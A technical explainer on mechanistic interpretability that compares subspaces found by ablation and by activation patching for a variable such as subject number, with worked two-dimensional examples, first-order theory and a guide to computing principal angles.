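# Measuring whether ablation-found and patching-found subspaces capture the same variable

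## The two objectives, and what "the same variable" can mean

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of that work consists of locating variables. For example, a language model that continues "The author near the senators" with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are", has to track whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers want to know where this information is in the model's internal state and whether the model uses it. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) starts from the common assumption that such a concept occupies a linear subspace, a small set of directions in the space of possible internal states.

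A researcher can search for that subspace in two ways. One is to look for the part of the state whose removal destroys the behaviour. The other is to look for the part that, when replaced with its value from another input, transfers that input's behaviour. The two searches can return different subspaces, even if the researcher labels both "subject number". How much a difference matters depends on what "the same variable" means.

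### Activations, subspaces and projection

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes it in layers. At each layer and token position it holds a vector of numbers, the activation or state h. In BERT, an older Google model that many studies of grammar use, h has 768 entries. A direction is a vector p of length one in the same space. The product pᵀh is a single number, the coordinate of h along p, and p times that coordinate is the component of h along p. A k-dimensional subspace is the span of k mutually orthogonal unit vectors, which form the columns of a matrix P. Then PPᵀh is the orthogonal projection of h onto the subspace, and h − PPᵀh is the rest of the state.

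As a two-dimensional example, let the direction for subject number be p = (0.6, 0.8) and the state at the subject be (5, 0) for "author" and (3, −1) for "authors". The coordinate along p is 0.6·5 + 0.8·0 = 3 for the singular and 0.6·3 − 0.8·1 = 1 for the plural. The component of the singular state along p is 3p = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting this component from the singular state leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is orthogonal to p.

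Ablation overwrites the component in the subspace with a constant:

h′ = h − PPᵀ(h − c)

Here c is either zero or the mean activation over a dataset. Patching, also known as an interchange intervention, needs two runs of the model, one on a base input and one on a source input. It overwrites the base run's component with the source run's:

h′ = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Replacing c with h_s turns the ablation formula into the patching formula, so the two interventions differ only in where the replacement value comes from. The field's vocabulary reflects this. In *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that "activation patching" often covers zeroing and adding noise as well as inserting values from another input. From here on, patching means only inserting values from another input.

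In the example, zero ablation of the singular state gives (3.2, −2.4), with coordinate 0 along p. The mean of the two states is (4, −0.5), with coordinate 2, so mean ablation gives (4.4, −0.8). Patching from the plural gives (3.8, −1.6), with coordinate 1. The choice of constant affects the result. If later layers treat low values as plural, zero ablation would make the network classify every subject as plural, because zero is below the plural value. The network would then fail on the singular sentences and pass on the plural ones. Mean ablation favours neither number, because the mean is halfway between the singular and plural values.

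Mueller and colleagues cite an argument for patching, that it only sets a component to values that some input produces. This is true of the component but need not be true of the whole state; in the example, neither sentence produced (3.8, −1.6). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a simple case of this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If the natural states fill a disc, combining the first coordinate of one state on its edge with the second coordinate of another can give a point outside the disc, √2 times the radius from the centre.

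### What each search optimises

The running example comes from Arora and colleagues, who generated many pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The base is "The author near the senators", with the answer "is", and the source is "The authors near the senators", with the answer "are". The distractor phrase "near the senators" is the same in both. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) explains that a model passes such a test when it gives the correct verb form the higher probability.

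For ablation, let ℓ be the loss on the behaviour, the negative log probability of the correct verb. A direct version of the objective is

maximise over P: average ℓ after ablation − λ · (average damage on other text)

The damage term can be any measure of how far ablation changes the model's predictions where subject number is irrelevant, and λ sets its weight. Without this term, the search could succeed by breaking the model altogether. For example, Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, intervened on words in BERT that have no grammatical number. Intervening along their number subspace did not harm the model's predictions of those words, but intervening along a random eight-dimensional subspace raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of 52.8 on average.

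Many removal methods optimise a stand-in for this objective, in that they aim to erase the information and leave behaviour to be tested later. Hao and Linzen used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier (a probe) to tell singular from plural states, removes the direction that the probe relies on, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats. An adversarial variant trains the probe and the subspace against each other to find the subspace whose removal hurts the best remaining probe most. Methods with the same goal can give different results. On a set of word vectors, *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) found a single direction whose removal erased all linear information about gender, while INLP had not erased it all after removing twenty directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) optimised for behaviour more directly, using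 gradient descent to find directions behind a model's refusal of requests and judging them by the effect of ablating them.

On the patching side the standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS), from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It begins with a causal hypothesis, a small program with named variables. For agreement the program has one variable, the number of the subject, which fixes the verb. For each pair the program supplies a counterfactual answer, the verb it would give if the base sentence kept everything but took its subject number from the source. The researcher then runs both inputs through the network, patches the subspace, and compares the output with that answer. With y_s for the counterfactual answer ("are"), the objective is

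minimise over P: average of −log p(y_s | base input, with P patched from the source)

Gradient descent updates only P, while the network's weights stay frozen. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of base-source pairs on which the patched network gives the predicted counterfactual answer.

Apart from the penalty, the ablation loss rewards any kind of failure, whereas the DAS loss rewards one particular new answer. Hao and Linzen draw the same distinction with their own intervention, which subtracts α times the component in the number subspace. At α = 1 this is zero ablation, and at α = 2 it reflects the state to the opposite side. They argue that a fall in accuracy from near 100% to about 50% shows only that the intervention has erased number, while a fall to near 0% shows that it has written in the opposite number. When they used eight dimensions and α =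 5 at every token position of BERT's eighth layer, the model went from 91.7% correct to 84.6% incorrect. So a subspace found by erasing information could also control the verb, although the change was 2.5 times the size of a plain reflection.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers commonly read ablation as a test of necessity. If the behaviour fails when a component is removed, the model needed that component. A successful patch counts as evidence of sufficiency, because changing only that component changed the answer. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) similarly treats ablation as evidence that directions are necessary, and adds a vector to test whether they are sufficient.

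Neither property implies the other. Suppose every sentence in the agreement task has the value 5 along some direction, and later layers need that value to produce any verb. Setting it to zero destroys agreement, but patching and mean ablation do nothing because the value is the same in every sentence. The direction is necessary in one sense, but it carries no information about grammatical number.

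Redundancy causes the opposite problem. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the embedded verb "admires" also marks the subject as singular. Hao and Linzen found that when the subject was the only cue to number, intervening at its position in the early layers (0 to 6) brought accuracy close to zero. When an embedded verb gave the same cue, intervening at the subject's position had no effect, even when they intervened at the embedded verb as well. BERT had spread the information over other positions. An ablation with no effect therefore shows only that the ablated copy was dispensable, and the model may still use the variable. A larger target can make the result clearer. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) removed a whole circuit for syntactic number from GPT-2, and agreement collapsed. A circuit is a part of the network's machinery,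 though, and so is coarser than a subspace.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) addresses redundancy within a single layer. It argues that ablating a single direction does not test necessity, and instead collects directions until a newly trained probe can no longer find the target, then ablates them all. In nine of ten cases, this reduced the models' performance by 0.78 to 0.98 in relative terms, while ablating random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 0.039. In the tenth case, a parity task, removing 23 directions brought a new probe down to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, but did not reduce the model's performance. A probe could read the information at that layer, but the model did not need it in that form. Removing a subspace can therefore erase a variable without destroying the behaviour, and the label "ablation-found" does not distinguish these subspaces from ones the behaviour depends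 on unless the study also tested the behaviour.

"Sufficient" also has more than one meaning. Patching leaves the rest of the base state in place, so success shows that the component is enough to change the answer in that context. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) ran a stricter test, which keeps only the component in the subspace (h becomes PPᵀh). A subspace for subject number could pass the patching test and fail this one simply because a verb also depends on tense and meaning.

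A flexible training search may also find a subspace that controls the output in a way the network never uses. Geiger and colleagues checked this by running DAS on a randomly initialised network that performed at chance. DAS could not raise IIA when the hidden layers were small, but it could when they were orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. Arora and colleagues trained DAS on arbitrary input-output mappings as a control. In the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, DAS had an average effect of 9.95 in log odds, against 3.42 for a linear probe's direction. After a correction for performance on the arbitrary mappings, the figures were 2.48 for DAS and 3.79 for the probe. A good part of DAS's effect on the output seems to come from the flexibility of the search.

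### Three claims about sameness

The strongest possible claim about an ablation-found subspace A and a patching-found subspace B is that they coincide, meaning P_A P_Aᵀ = P_B P_Bᵀ. The matrices P_A and P_B may still differ, since one subspace has many bases. Principal angles, the successive smallest angles between two subspaces, test this claim directly. In practice the test needs a noise floor, because two runs of the same objective with different random seeds or data will rarely agree exactly.

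A looser claim is that A and B are different subspaces but carry the same values. For every input x, the state's coordinates in one subspace determine its coordinates in the other through a fixed one-to-one map. Suppose the network writes subject number into two orthogonal directions, with the value 3 for singular and 1 for plural in both. The angle between them is 90 degrees, the maximum, but each coordinate determines the other. To test the claim, one can fit a map from A's coordinates to B's on some inputs and measure its error on others. The inputs must include sentences in which the candidate variables take different values. If no sentence has a distractor like "near the senators", the subject and the latest noun always have the same number, and a subspace for one will look like a subspace for the other.

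One can also leave out the values and claim only that A and B have the same effect on the output. Patching either one between the same two inputs then gives the same answer with the same probabilities, and ablating either one does the same damage. Different subspaces could meet this standard because of what Grant and colleagues call the behavioural null-space, the set of changes to a state that leave the output unchanged for every state in a given set. If what A and B write into the state differs only by such changes, no test of the output will tell them apart. The relevant measurements are cross-application (using each subspace in the other's intervention), tests on new prompts and counterfactuals, and steering (adding a fixed vector during generation).

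Comparing scores is a crude way to test whether two subspaces have the same effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) notes that, for tasks like the agreement example, IIA counts a patch as a success whenever the source's answer comes out more likely than the base's, by any margin. Two subspaces can therefore have equal IIA even if one makes "are" only slightly more likely than "is" and the other makes "is" nearly impossible. They can also succeed on different pairs. Comparing log odds pair by pair is much more informative.

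If two subspaces coincide, they have the same values and the same effect, as long as the intervention is the same. Having the same values doesn't imply having the same effect, or vice versa. For example, a model may contain two identical copies of subject number, with later layers using only one. Patching the unused copy then changes nothing, even though its values match those of the other copy.

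Conversely, two variables can have the same effect without having the same values, as in an experiment by Geiger and colleagues. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a 256-dimensional subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for the entailment relation between the two words, with an IIA of 100%. They then ran DAS again inside that subspace and found that it divided almost perfectly into a representation of each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace therefore had the same effect on the output as an entailment variable, but its values encoded the identities of the two words, from which the relation follows. The same check on a network trained to compare pairs of objects gave an IIA of about 0.5, which is chance, so that subspace seemed to encode only the equality relation.

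Steering offers a looser example. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors found by optimisation with vectors computed as a difference between average activations. In three models, the two kinds were nearly orthogonal (absolute cosine at most 0.04) but had comparable effects on behaviour. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) gives a reason for caution about such agreement, in the related setting where one network's states drive another. The transfer only has to reach a small set of states that suffice for each behaviour, so its success does not show that the two networks do the task in the same way.

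### The state of direct comparisons

The obvious experiment would train two subspaces at the same site in one model, such as the subject's position in a middle layer, one to destroy agreement by ablation and the other to reverse it by patching. It would then compare them by angle, transfer and steering. Searches of the preprint literature turned up no such study, so the evidence comes from comparisons that each lack at least one part of this experiment.

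The closest prior work is *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of facts about entities such as cities. *RAVEL* trained subspaces in Llama2-7B both by DAS and by adversarial erasure, then put both through the same patching test. A subspace for "continent", patched from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris, should change the continent to Asia and leave the language as French. The score averages success at changing the target attribute and success at preserving the others. Erasure scored 48.8% on unseen entities and 50.9% on unseen prompt templates, compared with 56.5% and 57.3% for DAS and 40.5% and 39.5% for replacing the whole state. So the erasure-trained subspaces did transfer behaviour selectively to some extent, though less well than the DAS subspaces, which had the advantage of a test that resembles their training. The erasure loss targeted what a probe could read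 and had no term for the model's answers. Each score is also the best over all layers, so the two methods may have scored best at different layers.

One of their findings, however, is some evidence that the methods are affected by the same structure in the model. Country and language were hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude, and the difficult pairs were the same for all five supervised methods, including erasure. But this result would also appear if the attributes were entangled in every subspace of the state.

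Most other comparisons use only one of the two objectives. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) measured angles between subspaces for different variables and tasks, all found by DAS. The seven methods in *CausalGym* include probes and differences of means, but Arora and colleagues ranked them by patching alone. The causal-variable part of *MIB* also relies on patching, and Mueller and colleagues found that DAS performed best there. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* compares removal methods with each other. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* applied ablation, isolation and patching to a single subspace. This can show that one subspace passes both kinds of test, but not whether two separate searches would have found it.

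## Theory: when the two objectives should select the same subspace

Ablation and patching differ only in the replacement value, so we can work out in advance when the two searches should agree. Tanyel and Ayvaz worked out which direction a patching search will find if it maximizes the effect. They used a first-order approximation, in which the change in the output is the change in the state times the slope of the output. We can apply the same approximation to ablation.

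### The effect of patching one direction

In the agreement task, z is the log odds of the source's answer over the base's, here "are" over "is". Δ = h_s − h_b is the difference between the source and base states, and w is the output gradient, the vector of how fast z changes with each entry of the state. Tanyel and Ayvaz evaluate w at the midpoint between the two states.

Patching along a unit direction d adds (dᵀΔ)d to the base state. To first order, this changes z by

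(dᵀw)(dᵀΔ)

The factor dᵀΔ is how far the two inputs differ along d, and dᵀw is how strongly the output responds to movement along d. If either is zero, the patch does nothing. The average over many pairs is

dᵀMd, with M = sym E[wΔᵀ]

where E is the average over pairs and sym A means (A + Aᵀ)/2.

M is a symmetric matrix with one row and one column for each entry of the state. Its eigenvectors are the directions it rescales without turning, and its eigenvalues are the scale factors. A single direction can have any average effect between the smallest eigenvalue and the largest. A k-dimensional subspace with basis P has the effect tr(PᵀMP), which lies between the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues and the sum of the k largest.

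Whole-state patching replaces the entire activation with the source activation. Its first-order effect is the trace of M, which is the sum of M's eigenvalues, so the first-order effects of a full set of orthogonal directions add up to the effect of the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the other directions is negative.

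### What a search for a larger effect selects

An objective that always increases with the average effect selects the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue. For a single pair, this eigenvector bisects the angle between w and Δ, because the effect is proportional to the product of the cosines of d's angles with w and Δ, and this product is largest when d lies midway between them.

Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with a two-coordinate state, where w = (1, 1) and Δ = (1, 0). Suppose the base state for "author" is (−0.5, −2), the source state for "authors" is (0.5, −2), and z = h₁ + h₂ + 2. The first coordinate carries subject number, and the second is the same in both sentences. The network scores "is" above "are" for the base (z = −0.5) and "are" above "is" for the source (z = 0.5).

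Here M has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), with eigenvalues 1.207 and −0.207. Whole-state patching and patching along the first coordinate alone both raise z by 1. The top eigenvector lies at 22.5° to the first coordinate, halfway between Δ at 0° and w at 45°, and patching along it raises z by 1.207. The increase is larger because this patch also moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which whole-state patching leaves unchanged. So even a perfectly trained search misses the direction of the variable by 22.5°.

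The DAS loss depends on more than the average effect, but it keeps falling as z rises until the source's answer is nearly certain. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore expect it to behave in much the same way. In the models they tested, the directions trained just before the output did lie close to the top eigenvector.

If the objective instead has a fixed target, such as an average effect of exactly 1, every direction d with dᵀMd = 1 is a solution. In the example, the solutions are the direction of the variable (0°) and the direction of the gradient (45°). In a state with hundreds of entries, the solutions form a large continuous set, so two runs from different starting points could return quite different directions even if both reach the target.

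Larger subspaces have a similar problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that if every pair has the same gradient up to a scale factor, a k-dimensional subspace has the same maximum effect as a single direction. The best subspace in that case contains the top eigenvector, but its other k − 1 directions can be anything orthogonal to that eigenvector and to the gradient. Two eight-dimensional subspaces of a 768-entry state could share the top eigenvector and differ at random in the other seven directions. The mean squared cosine of their principal angles would then be only about 0.13.

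### The ablation counterpart

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only patching and left the corresponding reference for ablation as an open problem. The extension below is a new derivation, and the worked numbers are also new unless a source is named.

With the constant c as the replacement value, c − h_b takes the place of Δ, so the average effect of ablation along d is dᵀN_c d, with

N_c = sym E[w(c − h_b)ᵀ]

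Here z must measure damage, so it is the log odds of the wrong verb over the right one for the base sentence. When the base and source differ in grammatical number, this is the same z as before. A search for the most damaging direction selects the top eigenvector of N_c, which for a single sentence bisects the angle between w and c − h_b. This analysis omits the penalty for damage to other text, which has no counterpart in the patching objective and could make the two solutions differ.

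Two published results come close to this. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write the first-order effect of any edit as the average of the edit times the gradient, and give its form for zero ablation, mean ablation and steering. They applied it to the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a state as a sum of a few features out of thousands. When they zeroed single features in four models, the gradient predicted the sign of the change in 91–97% of the cases with a nonzero effect. They used the formula to score given features, not to search for a subspace. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compare the replacement values, as described below.

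The two matrices coincide in one important case. Suppose that the researcher draws each source at random, independently of the base, from a distribution of prompts with mean state μ. For a given base sentence, the average of h_s − h_b over sources is μ − h_b. If w is the gradient at the base state, it does not depend on the source, and the average of wΔᵀ is w(μ − h_b)ᵀ. So M = N_μ. Mean ablation has the same first-order effect as patching averaged over random sources, for every direction, and the two searches should select the same subspace. (The midpoint gradient does depend on the source, but this adds only second-order terms.)

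*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) lists this kind of patching as an ablation method, called resample ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses how different it is from mean ablation, since mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many activations. Both views are right. The effects of the two methods differ by a second-order term, about ½ dᵀHd times the variance of the sources' coordinates along d, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of z. This difference can be large. For example, if a coordinate is +1 or −1 equally often and later layers use only its square, resample ablation never changes the output, but mean ablation does, because it sets the coordinate to 0, a value the coordinate never normally takes.

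### The example with three replacement values

The mean of the two states in the example is (0, −2), so mean ablation moves the base state towards (0, −2), a displacement of (0.5, 0). Zero ablation moves it towards (0, 0), a displacement of (0.5, 2). The first-order effects are exact because z is linear here.

| Intervention | Displacement | Selected direction | Effect of that direction on z | Effect of replacing the whole state |
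|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | (1, 0) | 22.5° | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Mean ablation | (0.5, 0) | 22.5° | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Zero ablation | (0.5, 2) | 60.5° | 2.71 | 2.50 |

Patching and mean ablation select the same direction. Mean ablation has half the effect, because the mean is halfway between the two sentences. Zero ablation selects a direction 38° away (cosine 0.79), mainly because it also removes the −2 in the second coordinate. That value carries no information about subject number, but z depends on it, and removing it pushes the network towards "are". Patching along the zero-ablation direction would raise z by only 0.67, about half as much as patching along the patching direction.

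In two dimensions, the angle between the selected directions is half the angle between the displacements (here 76°). No such simple rule holds in higher dimensions, because both searches use the same gradient. If Δ and c − h_b are orthogonal to each other and to w, the two interventions change the state in unrelated ways, but the two bisectors still have a cosine of 0.5. A moderate cosine between an ablation-found and a patching-found direction may therefore come from the shared gradient alone.

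Exact agreement can also mislead, because both searches can select a direction that the network does not use to compute number. If the gradient in the example were (0, 1), whole-state patching would do nothing, because later layers would not use the coordinate that differs between the sentences. Patching along 45° would still raise z by 0.5, because it would turn a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second. The second coordinate would be a dormant direction, one that can change the output but hardly varies on ordinary inputs. Mean ablation would also select 45°, with an effect of 0.25.

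Erasure methods such as INLP do not use the gradient. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that in the simplest case, where all pairs change the state along one line, a difference of means or a heavily regularised probe returns the direction of Δ. In the example this direction is 0°, so even an ideal erasure method and an ideal DAS run would differ by 22.5°. If w and Δ were nearly orthogonal, as they mostly were just before the output of real models, the expected gap would be about 40°. A study that compares INLP with DAS should therefore not take such an angle as evidence for two variables.

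### What breaks the equality

**Matched pairs.** Most patching studies use matched pairs, like the "author" and "authors" sentences, rather than random sources, so Δ contains little besides the target variable. Mean ablation removes everything that varies between prompts along d. Suppose the prompts also vary in tense, so the possible verbs are "is", "are", "was" and "were", and the ablation search maximises the loss on the exact right verb. Removing the tense then raises the loss, just as removing the number does. N_μ contains one term for number and one for tense, and the search may well return a tense direction if the tense term is larger. M contains only the number term, because the two sentences in each pair have the same tense.

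Measuring damage by the log odds between the singular and plural verbs of the right tense fixes the problem in this case. The tense term then averages out if the prompts are balanced and the output is linear. Mean ablation and patching again select the same direction, and mean ablation has half the effect of patching.

**The constant.** For two different constants and the same base sentences, the matrices are related by

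N_c = N_μ + sym(E[w](c − μ)ᵀ)

The choice of the constant c matters to the extent that the average gradient is nonzero and c is far from the mean. Zero can be far from the mean, and so can a mean over a different set of prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats a point from earlier work that there is nothing natural about the zero point. It also points out that mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the chosen prompts and keep what is constant. If c is the mean over general web text, ablation will also remove whatever the agreement sentences have in common, such as their shared template.

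In the example, the damage to the plural sentence has the gradient (−1, −1), because the wrong verb is now "is". Removing the −2 therefore harms the singular sentence as much as it helps the plural one. The gradient averages to zero over both sentences, so the formula's extra term vanishes and zero ablation selects 22.5°, like the other two interventions. These results hold only if the search maximises the average log odds. With the loss −log p of the right verb, harm to the singular sentence counts for more than help to the plural one, where the right verb is already likely. Zero ablation then selects about 59° even with both sentences in the data, while patching and mean ablation still select 22.5°.

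Ahmad and colleagues describe the same asymmetry with a scale they call the dose. For a coordinate with the value a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, a replacement value v has the dose

2(m − v)/(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

The dose is +1 if v leaves the prompt's own value in place, −1 if it inserts the partner's value, and 0 at the midpoint. Zero ablation is neutral only if the midpoint is zero. Along the 22.5° direction of the example, zero ablation has a dose of −1.66 for the singular sentence and +1.66 for the plural one. It pushes the singular sentence past the plural value and exaggerates the correct answer for the plural sentence.

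The ablation loss and the DAS loss also weight prompts differently, even when the displacements are the same. With two possible answers, the slope of the ablation loss in z is the current probability of the wrong verb, so the search gains most from sentences that already fail. The slope of the DAS loss is one minus the probability of the source's verb, so DAS gains most from pairs that have not yet flipped. If the network uses slightly different directions for easy and difficult sentences, ablation will favour the sentences that are easy to break, while patching will favour those that are difficult to flip.

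**Large interventions.** The first-order formula is reliable only while the gradient stays roughly constant over the intervention. Ahmad and colleagues provide some evidence of how large an intervention can be before the formula fails. In four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they changed the one or two neurons that carry most of a true/false judgement by different doses, and measured how the contributions of 81 later neurons and other weight directions responded. The contribution changed reliably with the dose for 68 of them. Straight lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the held-out values at ±½ well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Beyond −1 the response levelled off. Patching and pair-mean ablation stay within the range where the response was roughly linear, but zero ablation can fall outside it, as in the example.

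These measurements concern single neurons and a different task. For subspaces of the whole state, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the first-order formula was accurate just before the output but less accurate in earlier layers, where a patch can also change what later attention heads attend to.

### Contrast and level

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, reaches a similar result for whole components, such as attention heads. In his model, component i adds a fixed vector to the state, multiplied by a number αᵢ(x) that depends on the input. The decision depends on the sign of a score that is linear in the state, and βᵢ is the amount by which one unit of component i raises the score. Take two inputs A and B that should produce scores of opposite sign. His theorem is that

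- patching component i from A into B changes B's score by βᵢ(αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B)), the component's contrast
- ablating component i on B changes B's score by −βᵢαᵢ(B), the component's level on B

These are the first-order formulas for patching and zero ablation, with βᵢ in the role of dᵀw, and they are exact because the score is linear. Neither quantity constrains the other. His ablation edits the weights so that the component stops writing its term into the state. Projecting a direction out of the state would also remove whatever other components write along that direction, so the two kinds of ablation agree only if the other components write nothing along it.

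Khemais then constructs a case in which patching any single component flips the decision but ablating any single component does not. Each of the n ≥ 2 components has β = 1, α(B) = −0.5 and α(A) = 1, and the score of B is −1. Patching one component adds 1.5 and raises the score to 0.5, which flips the decision. Ablating one adds only 0.5, so the score stays negative at −0.5. With three components, ablating two brings the score to exactly zero and ablating all three brings it to 0.5. A researcher would therefore conclude that each component controls the decision if they only patched, and that none of them matters if they only ablated one at a time.

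He attributes the gap to redundancy, since the other components can still support the old answer. But the same numbers work with a single component if a constant of −0.5 elsewhere in the network supports that answer instead. The score of B is still −1, the patch still raises it to 0.5, and ablation still leaves it at −0.5. The construction needs a component whose contrast is large enough to flip the score but whose level is too small to do so.

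Failing to flip the decision is also different from failing to find the component. In his construction, all the components tie under both interventions, so there is no basis for the two searches to rank them differently. A small change would make the rankings differ. Suppose one component has α(B) = −0.1 and α(A) = 1, and another has α(B) = −1 and α(A) = −0.9. The first ranks higher under patching, with a contrast of 1.1 against 0.1, but the second ranks higher under ablation, with a level of 1 against 0.1. Replacing the component with the mean of its two values instead of deleting it would restore the patching order, because the effect is then half the contrast.

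The theory also gives a condition under which deletion acts like this neutral replacement. Suppose a set of components contains the entire difference between A and B, and its contributions to the score on the two inputs average to zero. Deleting the set then gives both inputs the average of their original scores, so exactly one of the two answers is wrong. If the contributions do not average to zero, deletion also shifts both scores by the same amount, as zero ablation did in the two-coordinate example.

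### Khemais's tests on small transformers

Khemais trained small transformers from scratch on a recall task. The input lists three key-value pairs, then a marker and a query token, and the network has to return the value for the right key. With marker A, the query is the key itself. With marker B, the query is a different key, given by a fixed permutation that the network has to undo first. Both formats have the same correct answer, so the network has to treat the query differently depending on the marker.

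In one network, his search found that a single component, the first-layer MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position separately), was usually enough to switch the format. Patching its output moved the output score slightly past the donor's own score (median recovery 1.043 over 20 pairs) and changed the network's answer in 85% of the pairs. Ablating the same component's weights left 57% of the inputs in the receiving format correct, so the network could often do without it.

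This result fits the theorem, but it comes from one site in one network. It also doesn't show whether two searches would have found different subspaces, because Khemais chose the ablated directions from differences between donor and receiver activations. Directions chosen from differences may do less well in a test that depends on the level. The ablation still did much of what one would expect. It disrupted the handling of the format but left the lookup intact, since 99.3% of the answers were either correct or made the specific mistake of reading the query literally.

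Another experiment shows how far real networks can depart from the linear theory. Ablating a single attention head in one network made it misread 93% of the inputs in format A, while format B stayed 96.3% correct. When Khemais also ablated the same layer's MLP, the network instead misread 97.7% of the inputs in format B and got 99.7% of format A right. If both ablations had met the conditions for a neutral deletion, they would have produced the same errors. For the larger ablation, the average contribution that should have been zero was bigger than the average score that should have remained.

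These exact conditions rarely hold even approximately. Across 39 combinations of ablated components in five networks, 44.5% of the input pairs collapsed to one answer as predicted, but Khemais's tolerance test guaranteed this collapse for only 10.0%. The median offset from zero was 14% of the difference between the two scores. Ablating a component in these networks therefore usually did more than remove the contrast that patching transfers.

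He also measured how much the components interact, as the largest gap between the score the linear model predicts after an ablation and the network's actual score. The larger the gap, the less often the linear model predicted the network's answer (rank correlation −0.83 over the 39 combinations). A cutoff that cleanly separated good from bad predictions in the first 14 combinations failed for nine of the full 39. On a second task, with a smaller network that had to look up keys from values as well as values from keys, the correlation was −0.90 over 15 combinations, though he had to lower his threshold for counting a component as relevant to get that many. A large interaction is therefore a useful warning sign, but no known cutoff separates the cases where the linear theory can be trusted from the rest.

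### Interactions with the rest of the network

Even two patching experiments on the same pair can disagree. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare two ways to test a component with a clean and a corrupted prompt. Denoising inserts the component's clean value into the corrupted run, and noising inserts its corrupted value into the clean run. The difference between the two effects is an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of everything else. It equals

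δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M is the change in the component's output, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output. The term is zero if the rest of the network is linear over the relevant range, and it grows with the distance between the prompts.

In their clearest example, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Restoring the attention head L9H9 in the corrupted run raised the score of the right name over the wrong one by 2.575, while corrupting the same head in the clean run lowered it by only 0.294. The head looks crucial in the first test and minor in the second, with an interaction of −2.281. Across all heads of GPT-2 medium, the two tests' importance rankings had a correlation of just 0.15 on this task. The correlation was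 0.996 for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ in one word.

The same term appears in the theory of subspace patching. If Δ is split into the patched part v and the remainder r, the second-order correction that Tanyel and Ayvaz derive for a patch is −½vᵀHr. This has the same form as Vaidyanathan and colleagues' interaction, with the rest of the state as the bypass. Swapping base and source reverses the sign of the correction. If the data contain every pair in both orders, the correction averages to zero at sites that all the information passes through, such as the last state before the output.

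Ablation studies lack this cancellation because they do not normally include the reverse experiment, which would restore the component in a run whose whole state is set to the constant c. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the interaction term, in their sense, is not defined for mean ablation, because no prompt produces the mean activation. An ablation search therefore always measures the component with the rest of the base run intact, which corresponds to noising. If the patching search runs on corrupted prompts and inserts clean values, the two searches can rank directions differently even where mean ablation and patching would otherwise be equivalent. A fair comparison has to use the same base sentences for both searches. For subject-verb agreement, the interaction stays small because the prompts differ by only one word, "author" or "authors".

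## Principal angles and overlap scores

In practice, an ablation search and a patching search will return different matrices, even where they should select the same subspace in theory. Principal angles measure how far apart the two subspaces are. They test the strictest of the three claims about sameness, that the subspaces coincide. Computing them takes a few lines of code and no further runs of the model, but they are hard to interpret without knowing what angles to expect between two unrelated subspaces and between two fits of the same subspace.

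### Computing the angles

Let the columns of a matrix A span one subspace and the columns of B the other. A has m columns and B has n, and each column has d entries, as many as the state. The computation has four steps:

1. Orthonormalise the columns of A and of B, for example by QR factorisation, so that they have length one and are orthogonal to each other.
2. Multiply to get the m × n matrix AᵀB. Its entries are the cosines between A's basis vectors and B's.
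3. Compute the singular values of AᵀB, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors along its main axes. There are min(m, n) of them.
4. Clamp each singular value to the range from 0 to 1 and take its arccosine.

The first singular value is the largest cosine between any direction in A and any direction in B. Each later one is the largest cosine between directions orthogonal to all the earlier pairs. The clamping only corrects rounding errors. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), which applied the same steps to training gradients, notes that a singular value can come out as 1 + 10⁻⁷, where the arccosine is undefined.

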